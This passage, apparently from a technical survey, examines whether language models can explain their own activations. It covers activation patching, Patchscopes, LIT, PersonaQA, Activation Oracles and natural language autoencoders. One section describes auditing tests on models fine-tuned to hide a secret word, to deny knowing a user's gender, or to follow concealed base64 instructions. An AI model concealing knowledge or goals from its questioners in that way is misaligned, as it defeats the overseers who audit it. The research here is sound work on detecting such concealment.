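**Activation patching.** To find out which activations affect an answer, an experimenter can copy one from a different run of the model. Suppose x is "Paris is the capital of" and x′ is "Rome is the capital of". The experimenter runs the model on both, then reruns it on x with one activation replaced:

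h(ℓ, t)(x) ← h(ℓ, t)(x′),

where ℓ is the layer and t the token position. If the answer changes from "France" to "Italy", that activation carried information that the model used to choose the country. A patch in a single layer rarely changes the answer, so Li and colleagues replace a block of eight or nine layers at once with the average of the block's vectors from the Rome run.

The reference answer is the result of the patched run. The explainer receives the Paris text, the token position, the layers and the vector from the Rome run. It has to predict whether the answer changes and what the answer will be. The prompt lists the possible answers, which are five countries and "unknown".

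In **input ablation**, the experimenter adds a hint, such as "The answer is B", to a multiple-choice question and runs the model with and without it. The explainer reads the question and the hint and predicts how removing the hint would change the model's answer. It receives no vectors from the explained model.

### Which models describe the features best

In the main experiment, several models learned to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues tested them on 1,550 features left out of training, on full activations from web text, and on differences between the activations for pairs such as the Paris and Rome sentences. The explainers had trained only on dictionary features, so the last two tests also required them to generalise. The table gives simulator scores, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.8.

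| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
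| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia descriptions | 43.3 | – | – |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small number of added weights. The nearest-neighbour baselines find the training feature most similar to the new vector and repeat its description. They are a useful comparison because a dictionary this large contains many near-duplicates, so an explainer could do well by memorizing the training descriptions.

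Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than either Qwen3-8B or a Llama model with nine times as many parameters explained it. The gap was widest on full activations, where Qwen did worse than a nearest-neighbour lookup. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves explanations.

But Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B and similar training but different weights, did just as well. The advantage therefore doesn't require the explainer to be the explained model. In a replication on features of Google's Gemma-2-9B, a language model judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia one, on a scale of 0 to 100. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 on its own features, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Li and colleagues attribute the instruction-tuned version's higher score to abilities it gained from instruction tuning. However,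 their hypothesis as worded fails here, because another model explained Gemma-2-9B better than Gemma-2-9B did.

### Vectors in unfamiliar coordinates

Two models can represent the same property along different directions. Suppose the bank's loan model stores missed payments in the first entry of an activation and income in the second, and another model uses the reverse order. If the other model reads the vector (3, 1) from the loan model, it will treat the 3 as income. Swapping the entries would fix the problem because the vector hasn't lost any information, but without the swap, the vector has less usable information for a model that uses different coordinates.

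Li and colleagues measured how closely other models' coordinates match those of Llama-3.1-8B by running the models on the same text and comparing activations at the same layer and position. The similarity was 96.6% for Llama-3-8B, 85.3% for the instruct version and 0.1% for Qwen. Qwen could still contain every one of Llama's features and score close to zero if those features lay along different directions.

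The 70B model provides a more direct test. With a random projection, it had to learn to read Llama-3.1-8B's vectors and to describe them at the same time. In the other version, Li and colleagues first fitted the projection, without using any feature descriptions, to map the 8B model's activations as closely as possible to the 70B model's activations on the same text. On held-out features, this step removed 93% of the 70B model's deficit relative to the 8B model trained with LoRA. It removed 56% of the deficit on full activations and 39% on activation differences.

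On held-out features, then, nearly all of the apparent privileged access came from differences between the two models' coordinates. The result for full activations is harder to interpret, because the projection was fitted to full activations from the same web dataset, which may have helped on the test. A poor fit may also explain some of the remaining deficit. The method matched layers by number, so layer 16, halfway through the 32-layer model, was paired with a layer only a fifth of the way through the 80-layer one. After fitting, the similarity between the two models was still only 21.5%. A better alignment might remove more of the deficit, but these results don't show how much.

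Coordinates could also explain why self-explanation needs so little data. After training on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama had reached 71% of its final judge score, and Qwen only 35%. The reported ratios imply that Llama's score was about 54 then and 76 after full training, while Qwen's was about 25 and then 70. But Qwen, unlike Llama, also has to learn a projection for each layer, which starts out random. The 1,024 training vectors span at most 1,024 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, and plain gradient descent leaves the projection unchanged in the rest, so Qwen's projection would still be random for much of any new vector.

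Li and colleagues also describe self-explanation as over a hundred times more data-efficient than the nearest-neighbour method. With 0.8% of the data, Llama reached 93% of the score that the all-layer nearest-neighbour method achieved with all of it, which fits a ratio of about 128. But the same passage gives the size of the nearest-neighbour dictionary as 32,000 features per layer, which would make the ratio about 32.

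A model needs very little training to read its own vectors. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and trained only an adapter,

f(h) = αh + b,

which rescales a vector h and adds a fixed vector b before inserting it into the prompt. For an 8B Llama model the adapter has 4,097 parameters. It treats every direction alike, so it can't learn what individual features mean. Yet its descriptions of unseen features were far better than those of the same model without an adapter. About 85% of the reduction in loss came from b, which is the same for every feature. When Pepper and colleagues inserted a zero vector, b alone produced generic descriptions in the style of the training data. Much of what an explainer learns may therefore be how descriptions are usually written.

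### Predicting the effect of a patch

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain how activation patching affects their own answers and each other's. An explanation is an exact match only if it correctly states both whether the answer changes and what the answer is.

| Explained model | Explainer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, without the vector | 59.9% |
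| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, without the vector | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% |

Each trained model predicted the effects of patches on itself better than the other model did. But Qwen's explainer kept most of its lead even when it never saw the patched vector, the only internal information in the question. It was still 5.8 points ahead of a Llama explainer that saw the vector. Llama's explainer kept about half of its lead without the vector. Li and colleagues didn't train an explainer to predict patches on the other model without the vector, so we don't know how much the vector helps in that case.

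Without the vector, the explainer still has the Paris text and can compute its own answer, which is the correct prediction if the patch has no effect. An outside model will sometimes answer the text differently, and its prediction will then be wrong even if it correctly identifies that the patch has no effect.

An explainer can also learn which patches usually change the answer. Li and colleagues balanced the dataset to discourage this, but their published counts for Llama still vary strongly with the tokens and layers patched. In the test set, patching the last token of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers changed the answer 449 times out of 478. Patching the words "is the capital of" in the last eight layers changed it 22 times out of 370.

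From these counts, we can calculate how well a predictor would do given only the type of token and the block of layers. If it predicted "changed" wherever most training patches of that kind changed the answer, without information about which answer option belongs to the second sentence, its F1 score on the listed test cases would be about 74. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed changes. The Llama explainer scored 73.9 without the vector and 77.5 with it, and Qwen with the vector scored 75.1. At predicting whether a patch changes Llama's answer, the trained explainers therefore did little better than a lookup table with at most twenty entries. The exact-match scores are better evidence that the explainers learned something, since a lookup table can't supply the answer itself.

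The explainers hardly needed to be told where a patch was. Removing either the layer or the token position from the question changed exact match by at most 1.3 points. In a separate test, Llama learned to identify both from the text and the vector with 98.7% accuracy, so the vector already contained this information.

### Predicting the effect of a hint

Coordinates can't explain the input-ablation results, because the explainer receives only text. In predicting how removing a hint would change Qwen's answers, Qwen scored 83.4% exact match and Llama 58.1%. For Llama's answers, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Before training, the two models scored 8.9% and 8.1% at predicting their own answers.

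The numbers were very different in the first version of the paper, from November 2025. Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did (33.1% to 18.2%), and Llama scored lower after training than before. The advantage of self-explanation on this task evidently depends on details of the set-up.

When a model does have an advantage in explaining itself, the advantage can come from computing the same answer again. Whether or not the hint matters, the reference explanation ends with the answer the model would give without it. The model can find this answer by working through the question while ignoring the hint, and then compare it with the answer it gives when the hint is present. This is the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed.

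The follow-up study *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that the correct explanations for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed on only 53% of hint questions. An outside model that simply reported its own behaviour as the other model's would therefore score about 53%. After training on thousands of examples, the outside explainers scored 58.1% and 56.7%. The hints were worded differently across the experiments, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the outside explainers learned little about the other model.

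Guo and colleagues also have more direct evidence for self-simulation. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour while penalising changes to that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed slightly, so some of the training labels became out of date. Where the old label and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hint questions, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% on whether the model would refuse a request. A model that had memorised the labels would have described the old behaviour more often than the new.

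The same thing happened with behaviour the model had just learned. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without giving it any explanations for those answers. It then predicted the effect of removing hints from the questions with 90.5% accuracy. Without that training, the explainer predicted these answers only at chance level. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* describes explanations that keep up with changes in a model's behaviour as a goal for the field. If training makes a model less sycophantic, for example, its explanations should change accordingly.

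Guo and colleagues tested whether answering and explaining use the same activations by patching activations at many layers and positions and measuring the effect on both. The two effects correlated at 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty on behavioural change, the correlation was 0.53, and the model's explanations matched its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. Training on self-explanations therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will explain itself by simulation, and some models seem to learn a description of an earlier version of themselves instead.

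*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and outside explainers with the same two models and found no privileged access, since each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. The questions were yes-or-no claims about behaviour on prompts that included real user conversations, whereas a hint question has a one-letter answer. The advantage may have disappeared because a model probably can't simulate its whole reply, as Binder and colleagues' results for longer outputs suggest.

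As with other self-predictions, an auditor who can run the model gains little from a trained explainer. The explainer only saves the auditor from running the query without the hint, and it is wrong about Qwen one time in six. It would be more useful for questions that are hard to test directly, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether training on hints carries over to such questions.

### Errors in the reference answers

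The Neuronpedia descriptions used as reference answers had a simulator score of 43.3 on held-out features. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on such descriptions, scored 45.1. The difference is small next to the standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7, and the simulator was itself trained on Neuronpedia descriptions, so its scores aren't fully independent of them. But if an explainer can equal or beat its reference answers, a mismatch between the two doesn't always mean the explainer is wrong.

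Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest possible score. They attributed 43.5% of the cases to poor reference descriptions, 11% to the judge, 18% to features that were active too rarely to characterise, and only about 27% to clear explainer errors. For example, the reference description of one feature was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", which the explainer correctly described as comparisons and contrasts. These percentages apply only to the lowest-scoring descriptions. Errors in the references may also have raised some of the other scores, where the explainer made the same mistake as the labeller.

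The judge also adds noise. Li and colleagues report 81% agreement between the judge and a person who compared pairs of descriptions, but this figure includes partial credit for near misses. The two made exactly the same choice in 64% of pairs.

An explainer can be more accurate than its training labels if the errors in the labels are random. Suppose 60% of the labels for one kind of feature are right, and the rest are spread over many different mistakes. The right description is then the most likely label, and an explainer that always gives it is right every time but matches only 60% of the labels. A second explainer that learned to reproduce the labeller's mistakes would be right only 60% of the time, but it would rank higher on a score for matching labels. The judge scores implied for Llama and Qwen, about 76 and 70, are close enough for this kind of error to matter.

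Pepper and colleagues make the same argument with an analogy to regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. They tested descriptions by having a language model write texts to match each one and checking whether the feature became active. On Llama-3.3-70B, the simple adapter's descriptions succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the original labels. A larger adapter, which can also treat some directions differently from others, reached 69.7%. Part of the adapters' advantage came from having more attempts. Each adapter could offer six different descriptions per feature, and adding five paraphrases to each label raised the labels' success rate to 60.4%. On an 8B model, the larger adapter and the labels tied in a different test, which measures how well a description helps to recognise texts that activate the feature.

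The most extreme example reported is a feature labelled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", a label shared by 50 other features. Texts written from this label activated the feature 2% of the time, while texts written from the larger adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", activated it every time. However, if a labeller makes the same mistake for many similar features, an explainer trained on those labels will learn the mistake too.

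An explainer can also tolerate only a limited amount of random error in its training labels. Guo and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the labels for hint questions with randomly chosen wrong answers throughout training. The model's explanations still followed its own behaviour when 70% of the labels were correct, but their accuracy collapsed when only 60% were.

Patching and hint removal don't depend on a labeller, because the reference answer is what the explained model did when the experimenter ran it. An explainer is wrong if its answer doesn't match that result. But these methods test explanations of something much narrower, such as whether "France" becomes "Italy" after one particular patch.

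## Whether a verbalizer reports the explained model's knowledge or its own

An engineer at the bank might take an activation from the loan model and ask in plain English, "Which country does this applicant come from?" A verbalizer can answer such questions, but it may answer from its own prior knowledge. If the activation reveals that the applicant's name is Mohammad Aziz, the verbalizer can guess "Pakistan" regardless of what the loan model has learned about him.

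### Passing activations into a verbalizer

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned activation patching into a way of asking such questions. The explained model reads a text, and the experimenter copies its activation h at one layer and token position. A verbalizer, often a copy of the explained model, then reads a different prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "The capital of X is". At a chosen layer ℓ*, the experimenter overwrites the placeholder's vector,

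h(ℓ*, X) ← f(h),

and the verbalizer continues the sentence from there. If the two models are the same, f can leave the vector unchanged. Otherwise, it converts one model's vectors into the other's coordinates. The verbalizer itself needs no training.

The verbalizer never sees the original text, so it can learn about that text only through h. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information. A vector that encodes only "France" would still lead to "Paris" in the prompt above, because the verbalizer can supply the capital itself.

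Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They insert the activation in place of five placeholder tokens and have the model summarise the "message" it has received. Since a language model tends to keep writing, they also calculate a relevancy score for each word tᵢ of the summary:

relevancy = P(tᵢ | earlier words, with h) − P(tᵢ | earlier words, without h).

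In "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the later words may score low because they follow naturally from "Mount Everest". But the score doesn't show whether a word reflects the explained model's knowledge or the verbalizer's. If the activation contains only the name Mohammad Aziz and the verbalizer answers "Pakistan", the word still scores high, because the verbalizer would have been unlikely to write it without the activation.

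Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the verbalizer to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from activations. The training data, called LatentQA, come from conversations in which a system prompt gives an assistant some trait, such as talking like a pirate. The verbalizer receives one layer's vectors for every token in the text, rather than the single vector used in Patchscopes.

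### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, began with a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to test Patchscopes and LIT. Each item has a text that mentions a subject and a question about that subject. For example, one text mentions the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The other five categories cover dishes' countries of origin, athletes' sports, athletes' positions, the makers of products, and constellations. An answer is correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens.

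For the input-only baseline, the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over the six categories.

| Explained model and verbalizer | LIT | Patchscopes | Input-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The baseline matched or beat both methods on average, although LIT did better on some categories, such as athletes' positions with Llama (0.66 to 0.59). The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. Patchscopes' average on the same Llama test rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Millicent Li and colleagues ran it on one processor after another instead of in parallel.

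The baseline has the same weights as the explained model, so it has the same knowledge of currencies and constellations. A verbalizer that reported this knowledge perfectly would only tie with the baseline, so the argument that a verbalizer using privileged information should have beaten it sets too high a bar for this test. A verbalizer that recovered the text from the activations and answered from its own knowledge would also tie. The benchmark can't distinguish between these two verbalizers, so it shouldn't be used as evidence of privileged information.

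LIT was much less accurate when the verbalizer came from a different model family. When Ministral verbalized Llama's activations, accuracy was between 0 and 0.20 in every category, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama was the verbalizer. Millicent Li and colleagues say that inadequate training might be responsible. Ministral may also have done poorly because Llama's activations use coordinates unfamiliar to it, a problem that lowered outside explainers' scores on feature descriptions.

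### Recovering the text from the activations

The second experiment tested whether a verbalizer could work by first recovering the text. Millicent Li and colleagues trained an inversion model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations in layer 15 of Llama. With the vectors for every token, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. With only the last token's vector, the best score was 13. Those reconstructions usually kept the sentence structure but changed the details, turning "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", for example, into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

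They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model, without activations. It averaged 0.64 across the six categories with reconstructions from all the tokens, the same as LIT. With reconstructions from only one token, it averaged 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes.

Patchscopes had an advantage in that comparison because it got 32 attempts at each item. The experimenters patched each activation into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and counted the item as correct if any output contained the answer. When they patched a layer-15 activation into a single layer, accuracy fell to about 0.10. In Millicent Li and colleagues' own results, LIT still scored higher than inversion on athletes' positions (0.68 to 0.58) and sports (0.83 to 0.76) when both were limited to one layer, which contradicts their statement that inversion always does better than verbalization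 under that limit.

The inversion results show that a verbalizer could get LIT's average score by recovering the text from the activations and supplying the rest from its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish whether LIT works this way.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer, even when the activations are the same. When the questioner stated that the currency of the fifty-cent coin must be the shekel, LIT replied that it was "indeed the Shekel". When the questioner was unsure and only suggested the forint, LIT corrected this to the New Zealand dollar. An engineer who states a suspicion in the question may therefore get it back as the answer.

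### Facts that only the explained model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Millicent Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 fictional people with six attributes each: country, food, drink, music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the explained model on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. In the test, the explained model reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer receives the resulting activations and must complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x".

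The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version swaps attributes between people, which makes him a Frenchman who likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. The fantasy version replaces every name and attribute with invented words, so he becomes Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, whose favourite sport is Zephyrball.

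Two more tests used a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. In one, the verbalizer also learned about fantasy people, but not the ones in the test. In the other, only the verbalizer had learned the facts. The table shows our persona's country in all five conditions, with Gravos standing for any person in the larger set. The accuracies are averages over all six attributes, with Llama as both the verbalizer and the explained model.

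| Version | What the explained model learned | What the verbalizer could draw on | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Aziz is from Pakistan | The name suggests Pakistan | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | Aziz is from France | The name suggests Pakistan | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy | Gravos is from Veloria | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy, both taught | Gravos is from Veloria | Veloria is a country | 0.24 | 0.35 |
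| Fantasy, only the verbalizer taught | Nothing | Gravos is from Veloria | 0.27 | 0.37 |

In the shuffled version, a verbalizer that reported what the explained model had learned would answer "France". LIT named the taught country for 3% of the people and the original version's country for 94%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a fluent, plausible answer can be unrelated to what the explained model learned in fine-tuning.

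Millicent Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer used its own knowledge, but "Pakistan" might also have come from the explained model. Both started as the same Llama model, so the explained model began with the same associations with the name, and training it on a few hundred biographies of a Frenchman called Aziz may not have removed them from the activation. The verbalizer's answer of "Pakistan" could then report the activation correctly and still be wrong about how the explained model would answer.

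The original version also shows how a weak baseline can mislead. When Ministral was both the explained model and the verbalizer, LIT named the right country every time, while the input-only baseline was right 3% of the time. The baseline often refused to answer or was still producing conversational text when it reached its 20-token limit. An experimenter who ran only this version might have concluded that LIT had read the country from Ministral's activations, but LIT's accuracy on countries was 1% in the shuffled version.

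The zeros in the fantasy version weren't due to poor learning by the explained model. When the experimenters prompted it with unfinished sentences about the people, it supplied the right attribute about 70% of the time on average. But the verbalizer had a harder task than in the other versions, because it had to produce a word such as "Veloria" that it had never seen and that wasn't in the text.

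### Guessing between a few answers

Patchscopes did best on sports and board games in the shuffled version, with accuracies of 0.24 and 0.27, both significantly above the baseline. Here again it had 32 attempts at each question. If a guess has a probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is

1 − (1 − p)^32,

which is 28% even when p is only 1%. To measure this effect, Millicent Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from a Llama model that received no activations. At least one answer was right for 19% of the questions about sports and 19% of those about games. Most of Patchscopes' apparent success on these two attributes therefore needs no access to the explained model.

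The verbalizer that learned about fantasy people may also have scored higher by guessing. Millicent Li and colleagues interpret its higher scores as a sign that a verbalizer needs to share the explained model's knowledge. But it had learned about 160 people, and they tested it on the other 40. It hadn't learned where Gravos comes from, only that Veloria is one of about ten countries that a fantasy person might come from. A random guess among ten answers is right 10% of the time, and always naming the most common answer does better if some are more common than others. LIT's average of 0.24 is too close to these guessing rates to show that it used information from the activations, though it could have used some.

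The condition in which only the verbalizer knew the facts further weakens that interpretation. Both methods scored slightly higher in this condition than when the explained model knew the facts, whereas a verbalizer that reported only the explained model's knowledge would have scored zero. The answers in this condition, including the correct ones, are therefore confabulations.

LIT's answers may not come from the verbalizer's memory of the facts either. Before its LatentQA training, the verbalizer could name the favourite sport of 97% of the people it had learned about. Given activations for those people, LIT named the right sport only 26% of the time. If the activations had clearly conveyed each person's name and the verbalizer had recalled that person's sport, the score should have been much higher. A simpler explanation is that the verbalizer had learned which answers were possible and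 picked one.

### Facts that may be missing from the activation

A low score can also mean that the activation doesn't contain the fact. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on 160 people to predict each attribute from the last token's vector in layer 15, then tested it on 40. Its average score was 0.25, about the same as LIT's. The probe predicted the right sport 25% of the time, although the explained model could supply it for 97% of people when prompted with an unfinished sentence.

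The probe's result isn't conclusive, because the probe had only about 16 training examples for each possible answer and 4,096 numbers per activation. But the facts are probably hard to read from the activation, because "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention a sport and the model may retrieve "Zephyrball" from its weights only when it needs the word. If the activation contains just the name, a verbalizer without the fine-tuned weights can't find the sport, however well it reads activations. The failure would then come from the choice of prompt and layer, not from the verbalizer.

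One of the paper's additional tests supports this explanation. Millicent Li and colleagues gave the explained model a list of a person's shuffled attributes, ending with "Their name is", so it had to work out the name. They passed its activations to a verbalizer trained on the original version, which had never seen this combination. From the last layers, the verbalizer produced part of the right name 14% of the time, but never a full name. The test failed completely without the words "Their name is". The researchers attribute the partial matches to the two models' shared parameters, which let the verbalizer finish a computation that was almost complete. Even so, the partial names depended on what the explained model had learned, since the verbalizer scored zero when that model had also learned the original version.

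### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded to an earlier version of the PersonaQA results. They suspected that LIT had learned too narrow a task, and trained verbalizers, which they call Activation Oracles, on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, from the LatentQA data;
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true;
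- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words before or after the tokens that produced the activations.

The last kind of training data needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much of it as they like. It also trains an oracle to recover nearby text, much as Millicent Li and colleagues' inversion model does. Training used activations from three depths of the explained model and from varying numbers of tokens, so that an oracle could work with one vector or a whole sequence.

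Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the activations enter the verbalizer. LIT replaces the placeholder's vector. When they tried this after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew to 100,000 times their normal length during training. They therefore add the activation v to the placeholder's existing vector h instead, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers without further adjustment, but it discards any information in the length of v. For the 70B Llama model, injecting activations after the second layer instead of the first improved accuracy by 1 to 11 points on three tests.

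Each oracle was trained on an ordinary model's activations and then had to explain fine-tuned versions of that model, without any training on those versions. The Taboo test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without ever writing it. An experimenter demanded the word, the model evaded the question, and the oracle had to name the word from the model's activations. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method with access to the model's internals.

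An explainer that saw only the prompt could not have produced this result. The prompts don't depend on the secret word, so it would give the same guess for every model and be right for one model in 20, or 5%. A second test used Gemma models trained to treat the user as male or female while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time on prompts that didn't reveal it. If the two genders were equally common in the test, guessing would be right half the time.

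A third test is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. A version of Llama-3.3-70B received secret instructions in base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits, and learned to follow them without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. Karvonen and colleagues say that the prompt alone doesn't reveal any of these secrets, but anyone can decode base64. An oracle could therefore succeed by recovering the decoded text, without learning anything found only in the model's weights. Prompting the model to reveal its instructions also worked better than the oracle.

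Karvonen and colleagues also tried subtracting the activations of an ordinary model from those of a fine-tuned one on the same prompt, which removes much of the information about the prompt. Given these differences, an oracle helped an auditing agent identify the general topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even though the prompt was a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The oracle did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

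### The oracles on PersonaQA

The original PersonaQA data weren't public, so Karvonen and colleagues made their own shuffled version with 100 people. They gave an oracle all the activations from "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked it questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training data. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's closed model, accuracy was 35%.

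This is an improvement on LIT's near-zero scores in the shuffled version, but far below the explained models' own accuracy of over 80% on open questions. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the people, models and questions were different. The comparison with an untrained verbalizer also doesn't rule out guessing, since training may teach an oracle to give short answers and favour common sports or dishes. A better control would run the same oracle on activations from a model that had never read the biographies. Any drop in accuracy would then have to come from the missing knowledge.

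Broader training data explains only part of the gains. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and test did best with all three kinds of data, and a smaller mixture with the prediction exercises usually did better than one of the same size without them. But for Claude Haiku on PersonaQA, all the training mixtures performed about equally well. In the Taboo test, choosing the right activation mattered as much as adding data. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts improved from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received just the activation at the start of the assistant's turn instead of the whole sequence.

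The explained models' knowledge also depended on how the question was asked. They could name a person's favourite sport, but they answered yes-or-no questions about the same fact correctly only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not be robustly present in the activations, which would limit any verbalizer. The Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models they explained.

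### What a changed answer can show

Together, the two papers show that verbalizers can report facts found only in the explained model's weights, as in the Taboo and gender results. They also show that verbalizers give specific answers when the explained model has no such facts, as with Gravos, whom only the verbalizer had learned about. These results would be very hard to explain otherwise. Accuracy on questions with well-known answers can't distinguish between the two cases. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess wrongly and aren't trained to express uncertainty, so the tone of an answer can't distinguish between them either.

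The difference between the secret words and the persona facts may be in how the explained model uses them. A Taboo model needs its secret word for every reply, so the word is likely to affect the activations on almost any prompt. A PersonaQA model has hundreds of facts and needs a particular one only when a question depends on it. If this is right, a verbalizer will be most useful for finding things that constantly influence a model, such as a hidden objective, and least useful for listing everything a model has learned.

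An engineer can test where a verbalizer's answer comes from by changing the explained model while keeping the text and the question the same. Millicent Li and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, using questions that the explained model and the verbalizer would answer differently. The bank could run an application through both its loan model and the model it was fine-tuned from, then ask the verbalizer the same question about each set of activations. If the answer is "Pakistan" both times, that answer isn't evidence of anything the loan model learned in fine-tuning.

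If the answer changes, the activations must have affected it, but the verbalizer, like a strong probe, may still have done some of the reasoning. In a summary of the oracle work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues about a user but hasn't combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the clues itself and report a belief that the model never formed.

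## Explanations trained to rebuild the activation

A verbalizer that answers questions may just repeat a suspicion stated in the question, as LIT did with the shekel. Training it also requires examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer for most activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, avoid both problems in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training explanations to rebuild the activation. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second turns the words back into a vector. Training rewards both models when the vector is close to the original, so it needs no labels. The researchers call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

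### How the training works

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the explained model. As in LIT, the activation h replaces a placeholder's vector in the verbalizer's prompt, but here h is first multiplied by a fixed constant. The prompt includes neither the original text nor a question about it. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. Its input is z inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction AR(z).

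After scaling every activation to length 1, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to reduce

L = average over h and z of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average over h of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the activations have a variance of 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, FVE is 0.7.

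Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word's vector. Training begins with a supervised stage called the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut snippets of text off at random points and recorded the explained model's activation at the last token. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each snippet that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Since Claude saw only the text, the verbalizer starts out imitating the guesses of an input-only explainer.

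The main stage makes two updates at each step. The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's latest explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because it chooses words by sampling and a gradient can't pass from the error back through the sampled words. Each finished explanation earns a reward of

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²,

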